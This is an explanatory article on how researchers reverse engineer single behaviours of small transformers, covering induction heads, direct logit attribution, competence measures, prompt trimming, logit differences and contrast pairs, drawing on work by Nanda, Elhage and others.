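# How researchers reverse engineer a single behaviour of a small transformer

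## Small transformers and what it means to reverse engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, but no description of the method those numbers carry out. Researchers try to recover that method by examining the network's internals. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, hence the phrase "reverse engineering".

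Transformers are the neural network design behind modern language models. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with transformers of two layers or fewer. Even models that small learn regular patterns from text. A typical project studies one such pattern, or behaviour, that can be stated as a task with right and wrong answers, such as closing a bracket opened on an earlier line of code. Neel Nanda, who worked on the Anthropic paper, wrote down a procedure for these projects in 2022. Understanding it requires some knowledge of what happens inside a transformer.

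### One prompt, from tokens to logits

Suppose the text so far is "Mrs. Dursley smiled. Mrs. Durs". Most readers would put "ley" next, and a two-layer transformer can do the same.

The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A program called a tokeniser builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair until it has about 50,000 entries, so common words become one token and rare words become several. A leading space is part of the token, so " Ralph" can be a single token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is two, "R" and "alph". If we assume that "Dursley" splits into "Durs" and "ley", the prompt has nine tokens: Mrs, full stop, Durs, ley, smiled, full stop, Mrs, full stop, Durs.

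First the model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. It also needs information about the order of the tokens, because attention on its own treats a pair of tokens the same way wherever they appear. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use position only in the step that computes attention.

From here on, each position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing, so after the last layer, the vector at position nine is the embedding of "Durs" plus everything the layers added at that position.

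Attention layers and MLP layers both add to the stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and these heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. They move it only forwards, so position nine can draw on positions one to nine but not on later ones. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a wider vector, usually four times as wide, applies a non-linear function to each number in it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Each number in the wider vector is a neuron. By convention, a "two-layer transformer" has two attention layers and two MLP layers, unless it is an attention-only model, which has no MLP layers.

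Before every read, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Of these operations, only the division is nonlinear, as Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model makes a prediction at all nine positions, but we are only concerned with the ninth, where the logit of "ley" should be high.

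### Dividing a prediction among the parts

The logit of "ley" is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector u, the part of the unembedding that belongs to "ley". Since the final vector is a sum, the dot product splits into a sum as well:

logit("ley") = u·e + u·h₁ + u·h₂ + … + u·m₁ + u·m₂ + …

Here e is the embedding of "Durs", each h is what one attention head added at position nine, and each m is what one MLP layer added there. If the total is 14 and a single head contributes 9, that head is an obvious place to start. An MLP layer's output can be broken down further, since it is a sum over neurons, each contributing its activation times a fixed output vector.

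Layer normalisation complicates the split because it divides the whole sum by a number that depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues absorb its linear steps into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a scaling factor. The split is exact once that factor is fixed at its value for the given prompt. A more serious limitation is that the formula counts only direct contributions. For example, a first-layer head might write something at position four that a second-layer head uses to make the right prediction at position nine. The formula leaves out this contribution from the first head, even though the prediction would fail without it.

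### Where a head attends and what it copies

Take one head, and let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j up to i by a matrix K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights Aᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to one. The head "attends to" position j when Aᵢⱼ is large. It then multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix V, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by a matrix O to bring it back to the width of the stream. Leaving out a constant scale in the scores:

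score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Written this way, the four matrices matter only as two products. Doubling Q and halving K would leave the head's behaviour unchanged, so there is little point in interpreting a query or a key alone. The product QᵀK, known as the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the product OV, the OV circuit, determines what an attended token contributes. In general, a circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The token at position i affects only the attention weights. Given those weights, what the head copies depends entirely on the tokens it attends to.

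This split let Elhage and colleagues work out much of what their smallest models do. A transformer with no layers goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding, so its prediction depends only on the current token. At best, it can act as a table of bigrams, which records how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer also has this direct path, which is the term u·e above.

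Adding one attention layer gives the model skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B → C" where C becomes more likely if the current token is B and A appeared anywhere earlier. In "keep … in → mind", for example, the QK circuit makes "in" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the logit of "mind". In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the logit of whichever token they attended to.

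Because the two circuits are separate, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the weights. Someone who saw only the model's outputs could notice the extra probability on "keep in bay" but not what caused it.

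### Induction heads

A bigram could complete "Mrs. Durs" if "Durs" is nearly always followed by "ley" in the training text, and so could the skip-trigram "ley … Durs → ley", but neither is a satisfying explanation. The two-layer attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues examined also had a more general method, which works even for names that never appeared in the training text. It uses two heads, one in each layer.

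Researchers call the first-layer head a previous token head because it attends from every position to the one before it. At position four, where the token is "ley", it attends to position three and copies the identity of the token there. The stream at position four now contains the identities of both the current token, "ley", and the previous one, "Durs".

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position nine, its query comes from the current token, "Durs". Its keys come from what the previous token head wrote, so the query best matches the key at position four, where the preceding token was "Durs". The head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies the token there, raising the logit of "ley". When the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

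Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any tokens A and B. A one-layer model cannot follow it in general. In the first layer, position four holds only its own token and its place in the sequence, so no head can identify it as the token after "Durs". The mechanism needs one head's output to feed into the keys of a later head, which is called K-composition.

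The first evidence came from running the model on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where some second-layer heads attended back to earlier copies of the token about to come, including the pieces of "Dursley". This was only a hint, since ordinary word statistics also favour "ley". Elhage and colleagues then fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Bigrams and skip-trigrams learned from real text would not help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this interpretation. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in the induction heads the eigenvalues for both the matching step and the copying step were strongly skewed towards positive values. The researchers worried that this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but they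 replied that K-composition can be large without being positive.

A bug in the team's software had hidden some of the connections between heads in the published diagram. The corrected版 diagram showed that two of the induction heads also take input from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-step account is still standard, although later tests showed that it was incomplete in other ways too.

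Olsson and colleagues went on to study larger models, where MLPs and extra layers make the weights much harder to read. They defined an induction head by how it behaves on repeated random tokens, without requiring a particular internal mechanism. This definition is practical, but showing that a head meets it does not explain how the head works or establish whether the mechanism found in small models carries over to large ones.

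### Two kinds of toy model

Researchers use "toy model" for two different things. A toy language model is trained on ordinary text or code, like a large model, but has only one to four layers. An algorithmic toy model is a small network trained on a single artificial task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a network that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face). The network uses a Fourier method, representing numbers as waves and combining them with trigonometry.

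Researchers had already studied the indirect object task in pretrained language models. In this task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". More recently, Adhikari (2025) trained attention-only transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. One layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy, so the task itself requires very few components. This is weaker evidence about how a model trained on ordinary text handles the same sentence, since that model has to use its heads for thousands of other patterns too and may already have parts that happen to be useful for this one.

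Researchers choose the task for an algorithmic toy model and know the right answer to every input, but they first have to find out what a toy language model can do. The procedure below is for toy language models, and many people who try it use a set of twelve that Nanda trained and released. The set has three families, each with models of one, two, three and four layers. One family is attention-only, another has MLP layers with GELU, a standard non-linear function, and the third has MLP layers with SoLU, which Anthropic designed in the hope of making single neurons easier to interpret. All twelve models have a residual stream 512 numbers wide and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

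Models with the same number of layers also started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order. If the two-layer GELU model can do something that the two-layer SoLU model cannot, the random choice of starting weights is unlikely to be the reason. Nanda also released about 200 snapshots of each model taken during training. Every model is meant to receive a special token at the start of the text and will probably work poorly without it. People still use the models, and the Hugging Face page for the one-layer SoLU model, Nanda's *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, shows about 23,000 downloads in a single month.

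### The procedure, and what would count as success

Nanda's procedure starts with finding a problem, or a type of text, that a toy model predicts competently. The researcher then makes the problem concrete by typing in text, editing it and watching how the predictions change. The researcher also deliberately looks for inputs on which the model fails, because it is easy to invent a sophisticated explanation for a simple behaviour. The next step is to choose a clean, minimal input that shows the behaviour well, preferably one whose answer is a single token. It helps to pick a wrong answer and measure the difference between its logit and that of the right answer. It also helps to write a second prompt, as similar as possible to the first and with the same number of tokens, for which the right and wrong answers swap. After these steps, the researcher traces the prediction back through the model.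 Nanda suggests starting with direct logit attribution, which is the division of a logit described above, and activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the output changes.

Researchers have reverse engineered a behaviour when they can name the parts of the model that produce it, say what each part computes, and explain how the parts combine to give the prediction. This is close to what philosophers of science mean by a mechanistic explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. It adds that finding a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of the phenomenon. This is a reason to treat the early, purely behavioural steps of Nanda's procedure as a substantive part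 of the work. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into taking the network apart, describing the parts and their interactions, and checking that the description is right.

By this standard, the induction account is an attempt at an explanation. It specifies two heads, what each one does, and how the output of one reaches the other, and it predicts what the model will do on text unlike anything in training. "The model repeats what came next last time" would not be enough, since it describes the behaviour without explaining what happens inside the model. A list of the five heads whose removal hurts the prediction most would also fall short, because it locates the behaviour without explaining what any of the heads does.

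Researchers agree less on how complete the account has to be. Elhage and colleagues concluded, with qualifications, that they fully understood one-layer attention-only models. They could interpret every weight in terms of tokens, and no part of the algorithm remained mysterious. But a single expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to hold in one's head, and they compared their position to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes brevity in its goal, which is to explain small parts of the network, each with a short description, so that the explanations can eventually add up to an account of the whole.

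Researchers also have some doubt about what the parts should be. Heads and neurons are convenient because the architecture already contains them, but they often don't correspond to any single function, and Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division into parts. They think the better division is the one that is more useful for the purpose at hand, such as predicting what the model will do or changing it. Whole heads have served these purposes fairly well for one behaviour in a small attention-only model. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP neurons, which is partly why they left out the MLP layers.

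## Choosing a behaviour the model predicts well

Nanda's procedure begins with finding a task the model is good at. A model is competent at a task if it predicts the right answer clearly more often, or with clearly higher probability, than chance and simple word statistics would allow. The comparison with word statistics is needed because a model can look skilled at a task that a table of common word pairs would do just as well. There is no agreed threshold for "clearly", and in practice researchers take several measurements and compare them with a baseline.

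### Measuring competence

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer the highest score. How high an accuracy is good depends on how many answers are compared. A random guess is right 0.002% of the time when the options are the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but half the time when they are the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. Accuracy also ignores the margin, so a right answer that ranks first with a probability of 0.2 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.9.

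Log probability shows how strongly the model favours the right token. It is ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and is measured in nats. A perfect prediction scores 0, a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51, and an even spread over 50,000 tokens scores −10.8. Its negative is the loss that training reduces.

Neither measure shows whether simple word statistics could have done the same job. For that, the researcher subtracts the log probability that a simpler predictor gives the same token:

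gain = ln p(model) − ln p(baseline) = ln [p(model) / p(baseline)]

The usual first baseline is a bigram table. In the Python line "for item in basket: print(", the next token should be "item". Suppose a two-layer model gives "item" a probability of 0.6, while a bigram table, which uses only the opening bracket, gives it 0.02. The model's log-probability is higher by ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, so the bigram table cannot account for the prediction. A skip-trigram still might, since "item" appeared earlier in the line and a single head could copy it. A one-layer attention-only model is a good baseline for testing this. If it gives "item" a probability of 0.3, only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, is left for a more elaborate mechanism to explain.

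Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" in 95% of cases. A model that always ranks "Obama" first after "Barack" is right 95% of the time, far above chance, but a bigram table is right just as often. The accuracy therefore shows only that the model has learned one entry in a lookup table.

Gain can mislead too, as the last row of this table of invented figures shows.

| Right token | Model's probability | Bigram's probability | Model's log probability | Gain | Gain with a floor of −6 |
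|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama" after "Barack" | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "item" after "print(" | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.51 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A very surprising word | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −9.2 | 4.6 | 0 |

The surprising word has the largest gain, although the model almost never predicts it. Nanda avoids this problem when comparing two models by counting any log probability below −6 (a probability of about 0.0025) as −6. Otherwise, the comparison mostly picks out places where the weaker model was badly wrong.

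Simple word statistics can match many of a transformer's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with rules that take up to seven preceding tokens, may ignore some of them, and predict the token that most often came next in the training text. The top choice of a 160-million-parameter model matched that of the rules for 79% of tokens in a collection of simple children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. These figures somewhat overstate the match, because Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, and he calls the result a description rather than an explanation. Still, when a small model predicts a token correctly, short-range counts are the first explanation to consider. They may also be part of the real mechanism, since *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies weights inside transformers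 that are necessary and sufficient for their bigram predictions.

Researchers often also use the logit difference between the right answer and one wrong answer. It equals the difference in their log probabilities, because softmax divides both by the same total. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on the indirect object task in three ways. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with a word like "the", which takes probability from both names. The 99.3% still shows clear competence, since the prompts used random names and a bigram table, which predicts from the word "to" alone, would favour the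 right name only about half the time.

### Where to look

The most direct way to find a behaviour is to run a model over a lot of text and read its top predictions at every token. Nanda made a tool that displays the top ten. Most of these predictions are uninteresting, so it helps to sort the tokens first. The researcher runs an n-layer model and an (n+1)-layer model over the same text, subtracts their log probabilities token by token, and starts with the tokens that the deeper model predicts better by the largest margin. Comparing a one-layer model that has an MLP with an attention-only one picks out tokens where the MLP matters.

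Nanda also suggested specific abilities that an extra layer might add, such as recognising a repeated name when its tokens differ. The name " Claire" is one token with a leading space, but two tokens, "Cl" and "aire", without it. If the two-token form appears first and the one-token form later, a simple induction head has no earlier copy to match. A three-layer model might handle this case, and a researcher could check in a few minutes.

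Researchers can also find candidate behaviours by looking at what activates a model's neurons. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the passages that most activate each neuron in several models. If every passage shown for a neuron stops just before a closing bracket, bracket closing is worth testing. This is only a lead, because the top passages are a tiny, extreme sample of the text that activates the neuron.

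Nanda recommends code for a first project, which is much more regular than prose. For example, a variable can be followed by ".append" if it holds a list, or by ".update" if it holds a dictionary. The docstring behaviour, in which a model names a function's arguments in the right order, came from Python code. A team at OpenAI later wrote twenty small Python tasks by hand.

Some people start without a task in mind. One reader told Nanda that he had loaded the one-layer SoLU model and felt lost. The indirect object tutorial had come with a clear benchmark, but he did not know what this model could do, and testing a ready-made list of abilities would limit him to that list. Nanda pointed him to Neuroscope and more generally recommended "maximising surface area", which means looking at as many details of the model's behaviour as possible for a chance of noticing something odd or interesting.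 He advises anyone who feels stuck to pick a purpose, and exploring the model this way is enough of one for a while.

A program can do some of the gathering. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) describes an experiment on 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million non-embedding parameters predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above about 0.9. For each token, the researchers computed the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that the model uses the same parts to predict them. They left out tokens the model got wrong, since there may be no working mechanism behind those, and tokens that simple induction could predict, since these were so common. Many of the 400 groups were coherent, including one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. However, a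 much simpler model might also predict some of the tokens that pass the loss threshold. When the researchers repeated the exercise on children's stories with a looser threshold, one group was "time" after "Once upon a", which a short n-gram also predicts well.

### What makes a good candidate

Most things a model does well are poor subjects for a first study, so researchers look for behaviours with a few properties that make the later steps easier.

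The answer should be a single token. If a word is split into several tokens, the later ones are usually easy to predict once the model has the first, and predicting them may depend on different, simpler parts of the network. A score for the whole word would combine these different computations. Scoring only the first token avoids this, but it can't distinguish the right answer from a wrong one that begins with the same token.

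The researcher should also be able to generate prompts for the behaviour from a template. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, using only names that are a single token. The result on any one prompt might depend on a quirk of its names, but with a template the researcher can average over thousands of combinations. The researcher can also change the names without changing the grammar.

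Ideally, the researcher could write a short program that gives the right answer. *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, an AI safety lab's public request for new behaviours, gives the example of acronyms, as in "the Big Government Agency (" followed by "BGA", where the program would take the first letter of each capitalised word. Such a program can label any number of examples, and a text search can find real cases in the training data. The indirect object task is a little worse in this respect, because its sentences are harder to find by pattern matching.

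A behaviour that follows a programmable rule is also more likely to have a readable mechanism inside the model. *An introduction to language model interpretability*, which Redwood used as training material, compares three kinds of prediction. Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" needs only memory. Choosing between "is" and "was" can depend on many faint clues about tense, and a model can keep improving by using more of them. Tasks like the indirect object one fall between these, because the answer is already in the prompt and a simple algorithm does much better than memorised statistics. Researchers want this last kind of behaviour, in a model just large enough to have learned the algorithm, because an algorithm is much easier to read from the weights than a large collection of weak clues.

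Frequency in the training text also matters, because training reduces the average loss over all tokens. Using weights to predict a common pattern lowers that average enough to be worthwhile, which may not be true of a rare pattern. Behaviour on strange prompts can be a side effect of something else. For example, one OpenAI model repeated the words in a loop when given "This&is&a&sentence&", probably because repetition is a reasonable fallback on unfamiliar text.

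Finally, the task should not be solvable with a bigram or skip-trigram. Researchers already understand these mechanisms fairly well in small attention-only models, and a researcher who overlooks one may spend weeks looking for an algorithm the model doesn't use.

### Borderline cases

An accuracy of 50% is a strong result if a model is choosing among 50,000 tokens and a bigram table gets 2%, but it is no better than chance if the model is choosing between two names. Redwood's request set a lenient standard, under which the model only had to give the expected answer a high enough probability, even if it ranked another answer first. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, are stricter. They argue that studying a circuit makes sense only for behaviours a model shows reliably, and they drop tasks on which its accuracy is poor.

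The lenient standard is enough for picking a task to explore, but a middling score may average over prompts the model always gets right and prompts it always gets wrong, in which case the real behaviour is narrower than the task. Even a good score can hide differences in how the model handles variants of a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object sentence, and searched for a circuit on each. They then tried circuits on other variants of the same task. Both circuits carried over in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one did in 86 pairs, which may mean that one mechanism contains the other, and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on that item but only 27% on the eighth. Repeated sequences were much more uniform, with both circuits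 carrying over in all nine pairs.

The models in that study had between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, and a toy model has less capacity for several mechanisms. It still takes very little work to score each template and each position separately before treating them as one behaviour. Rai and colleagues go further and group the prompts by which connections in the model matter for each one, then look for a separate circuit for each group.

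A model may be unable to do the chosen task at all. Malick wanted to study transitive reasoning in *Finetuning Provides a Window Into Transformer Circuits*, a Stanford course project. A typical prompt states that all a are b and all b are c, then asks for the word after "all a are", with random nouns in place of the letters. GPT-2 small got one prompt in 3,000 right. Its logit difference was −0.38, meaning that on average it gave a higher logit to b, which appears twice in the prompt, than to the correct answer, c. By any of the measures above, the model had no transitive reasoning behaviour to explain.

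Malick therefore trained the model further on examples of the task. Three versions, trained on 15,800, 47,400 and 79,000 examples, reached 82%, 90% and 91% accuracy. The third had a much larger logit difference than the second, 41 against 30, but a worse loss, 0.89 against 0.50, so the logit difference alone would have made it look much better. It had also lost some ordinary language ability, and completed one prompt by repeating "alive" until it reached the length limit.

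Fine-tuning of this kind gives the researcher a competent model, but a different one from the original. Malick found that a set of heads chosen using one fine-tuned version often worked better in a more heavily fine-tuned version, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits. But all the models compared had been fine-tuned, so the result does not show that the original GPT-2 had a transitive-reasoning circuit to strengthen. The original model's score gives little reason to think it did.

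A researcher can train a model from scratch to perform the behaviour, as Adhikari did with the symbolic indirect object task, and continue until it stops making errors. This also prevents the model from using everyday word statistics instead, as a text model could. But because the researcher trained the model to perform the behaviour, the result doesn't show that a model would learn it from ordinary text.

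### Selection bias

These criteria favour behaviours that are likely to have tidy explanations. Wang and colleagues chose the indirect object task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and members of the team have called this sort of work "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. If researchers study only such tasks, they may come to believe that models are mostly made of neat algorithms. Unreported failures make this worse, because a team that tries ten behaviours and publishes only the one it could explain doesn't show readers how often the method works.

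There is some evidence that the behaviours researchers choose are unusual. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tracks the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. The loss on a few tokens drops suddenly at one size, as it might if a single new mechanism had appeared. The loss on most tokens falls at several sizes, which suggests that many mechanisms each help a little. This interpretation assumes that models learn in discrete pieces, which the paper acknowledges may not be true. The paper also found that tokens with almost no loss are the most common kind but contribute little to the average loss. A search limited to confident, correct predictions therefore leaves out most of the tokens that models still predict poorly.

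Researchers usually defend choosing easy tasks by saying that a new field has to begin with problems it can solve. Nanda recommends easy problems for learning the skills, but agrees that the real aim is to solve less hand-picked ones. An easy task can also turn out to be less tidy than expected. In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that usually copy the name and found that spare heads took over, which nobody would have included in a simple program for the task. These are good arguments for individual studies, but they don't justify generalising from those studies to models as a whole, and they lose force if researchers never move on to harder problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field, also urges researchers to take on problems that matter and not only toy ones.

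Researchers can also reduce the bias by collecting behaviours before anyone has judged how easy they are to explain. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sampled 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. For each token, they estimated how every attention head in a 14-million-parameter model would respond if that token, in that context, had slightly more weight in the training data. They then grouped tokens with similar responses and found 510 clusters they could interpret, such as words that open a sentence, the exponent 2 in algebra, and the left bracket of a function. Clustering still favours patterns that stand apart from the rest, and a cluster does not explain how the model makes its predictions. But a researcher could draw behaviours at random from such a catalogue, try to reverse engineer each one, and publish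 the failures along with the successes.

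## Reducing the behaviour to one minimal input and its contrast

Passages from real text usually contain many words that don't affect the prediction, and a head might attend to any of them. So before looking inside the model, the researcher cuts the passage down to a minimal input, the shortest and cleanest prompt that still shows the behaviour well, and writes a second prompt to compare it with.

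### Trimming the prompt

The researcher deletes or replaces one word or phrase, runs the model again, and keeps the change if the right answer is still about as probable. Suppose a two-layer model predicts "Hart" at the end of the first prompt below. With invented probabilities, the trimming might go like this:

| Change | Prompt after the change | Probability of "Hart" | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
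| None | The club said its new coach was Alex Hart, a former player. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | 0.62 | |
| Delete "a former player" | The club said its new coach was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | 0.64 | Yes |
| Simplify the opening | Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | 0.61 | Yes |
| Shorten the second sentence | Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex | 0.58 | Yes |
| Replace the first "Alex" | Her name was Sarah Hart. When Alex | 0.05 | No |
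| Delete "Her name was" | Alex Hart. When Alex | 0.21 | No |

Undoing the last two changes leaves "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", an example from the beginners' tutorial *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. The fifth row shows that the behaviour requires the repeated first name. The drop in the sixth row could occur simply because the first "Alex" now opens the text without a leading space, so a simple induction head has no earlier copy to match, as in the " Claire" example.

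A program can make the early cuts. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of final tokens from which a model still ranks the right token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. In long documents, 75–80% of the predictions they tested needed no more than the last 96 tokens. They tested only predictions that the model got right with the full text. They never tried fewer than 32 tokens, so the last cuts still have to be made by hand. They hid the earlier tokens from attention instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens kept their positions.

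Trimming can go too far. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed whichever word mattered least to a model's confidence. One reading-comprehension question was about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the accompanying text mentioned two teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. The model still gave the right answer, with about the same confidence, when the question had shrunk to "Where did practice Super?". People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions from this dataset, against 81 on the originals. These were older models that did not predict text, but a language model could likewise keep making the same prediction on a prompt that no longer poses the task. It is sensible to stop at the shortest prompt from which a person could still work out the answer.

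The order of deletions also matters. In another of their examples, "advertisement" went from the most important word in the question to the least important after one other word was deleted. If either of two clues in a prompt is enough to produce the behaviour, deleting each one separately makes both look irrelevant.

### Why the answer should be one token

A model assigns a probability to a two-token answer in two steps. If "Dursley" splits into "Durs" and "ley", then after "Mrs.":

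ln p("Dursley") = ln p("Durs" | "Mrs.") + ln p("ley" | "Mrs. Durs")

The first term requires the model to work out whose name is coming, while a bigram might be enough for the second.

Models seem to treat the first piece of a word differently from later pieces. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that later pieces end up easy to predict, and *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that first pieces benefit more from extra earlier text. According to *Information Flow Routes* (2024), some parts of a model specialise in processing first pieces and others in later ones.

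Researchers can also study answers longer than one token. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small and traced the prediction to eight attention heads. They believed theirs was the first study of this kind to cover several consecutive answer tokens. The usual approach is to put the correct earlier tokens into the prompt and measure each later token in turn. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, this assumes that the model got the earlier tokens right, so it measures a series of one-token tasks rather than the model's ability to produce the whole answer unaided.

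Even with a one-token answer, a researcher who looks up the logit of "Hart" instead of " Hart" is measuring the wrong token.

### The logit difference

Let a be the right answer and b a chosen wrong one, with logits z(a) and z(b). Writing Z for the total that softmax divides by:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Z, so ln p(a) = z(a) − ln Z

p(b) = exp(z(b)) / Z, so ln p(b) = z(b) − ln Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ln Z:

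ln p(a) − ln p(b) = z(a) − z(b)

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" 11, the difference is 3, so "Paris" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "Rome". Each answer's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. If no other token is plausible, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. If "the" has a logit of 16, they fall to about 12% and 0.6%, but the odds are still about 20 to 1.

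This makes the logit difference useful for studying one choice in isolation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains that a head that raises the logit of every name equally isn't part of the mechanism for choosing between Mary and John, and its effect cancels in the difference. Each part of the model also adds its own amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on probability depends on everything else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

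Measuring probability can also miss parts of the model that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the indirect object task. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the altered prompt had already reduced that name's average probability to 0.03, so it had little room to fall further. They found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

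### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two prompts of equal token length that differ in one respect and have different right answers. Nanda's example is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum, which it should complete with "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still uses a version of this pair. With invented logits:

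| Landmark | "Paris" | "Rome" | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Colosseum | 12 | 13 | −1 |

Subtracting along a row cancels whatever raises both answers equally, such as signs in the prompt that the next word is a city and probably a European capital, or the fact that both names are common words. But "Paris" may be the more common name, and the model may favour it whatever the landmark. Here that bias is 1, the average of 3 and −1. Subtracting one row's difference from the other's cancels the bias and leaves a gap of 4 that depends on the landmark.

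The pair can't be used to explain anything that cancels. A researcher who traces the gap of 4 may find where the model retrieves the city for each landmark, but not how it comes to name a city at all. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts doesn't reveal the parts of the model that detect a political leader or favour a country as the answer, because those parts behave the same way on both.

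The logit difference can also rise because a change has damaged the model. "Rome" starts out ahead on the Colosseum prompt, so damage that makes the model's predictions more even will lower "Rome", which looks like a move towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

### What each corruption isolates

Researchers often call the original prompt "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". The choice of corruption determines which question the comparison can answer. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre isolates how the model recalls the landmark's location. Translating the prompt into Italian isolates the language, though the model may still use the same mechanism to recall the fact. Changing "city" to "country" isolates which fact about the Colosseum the model looks up.

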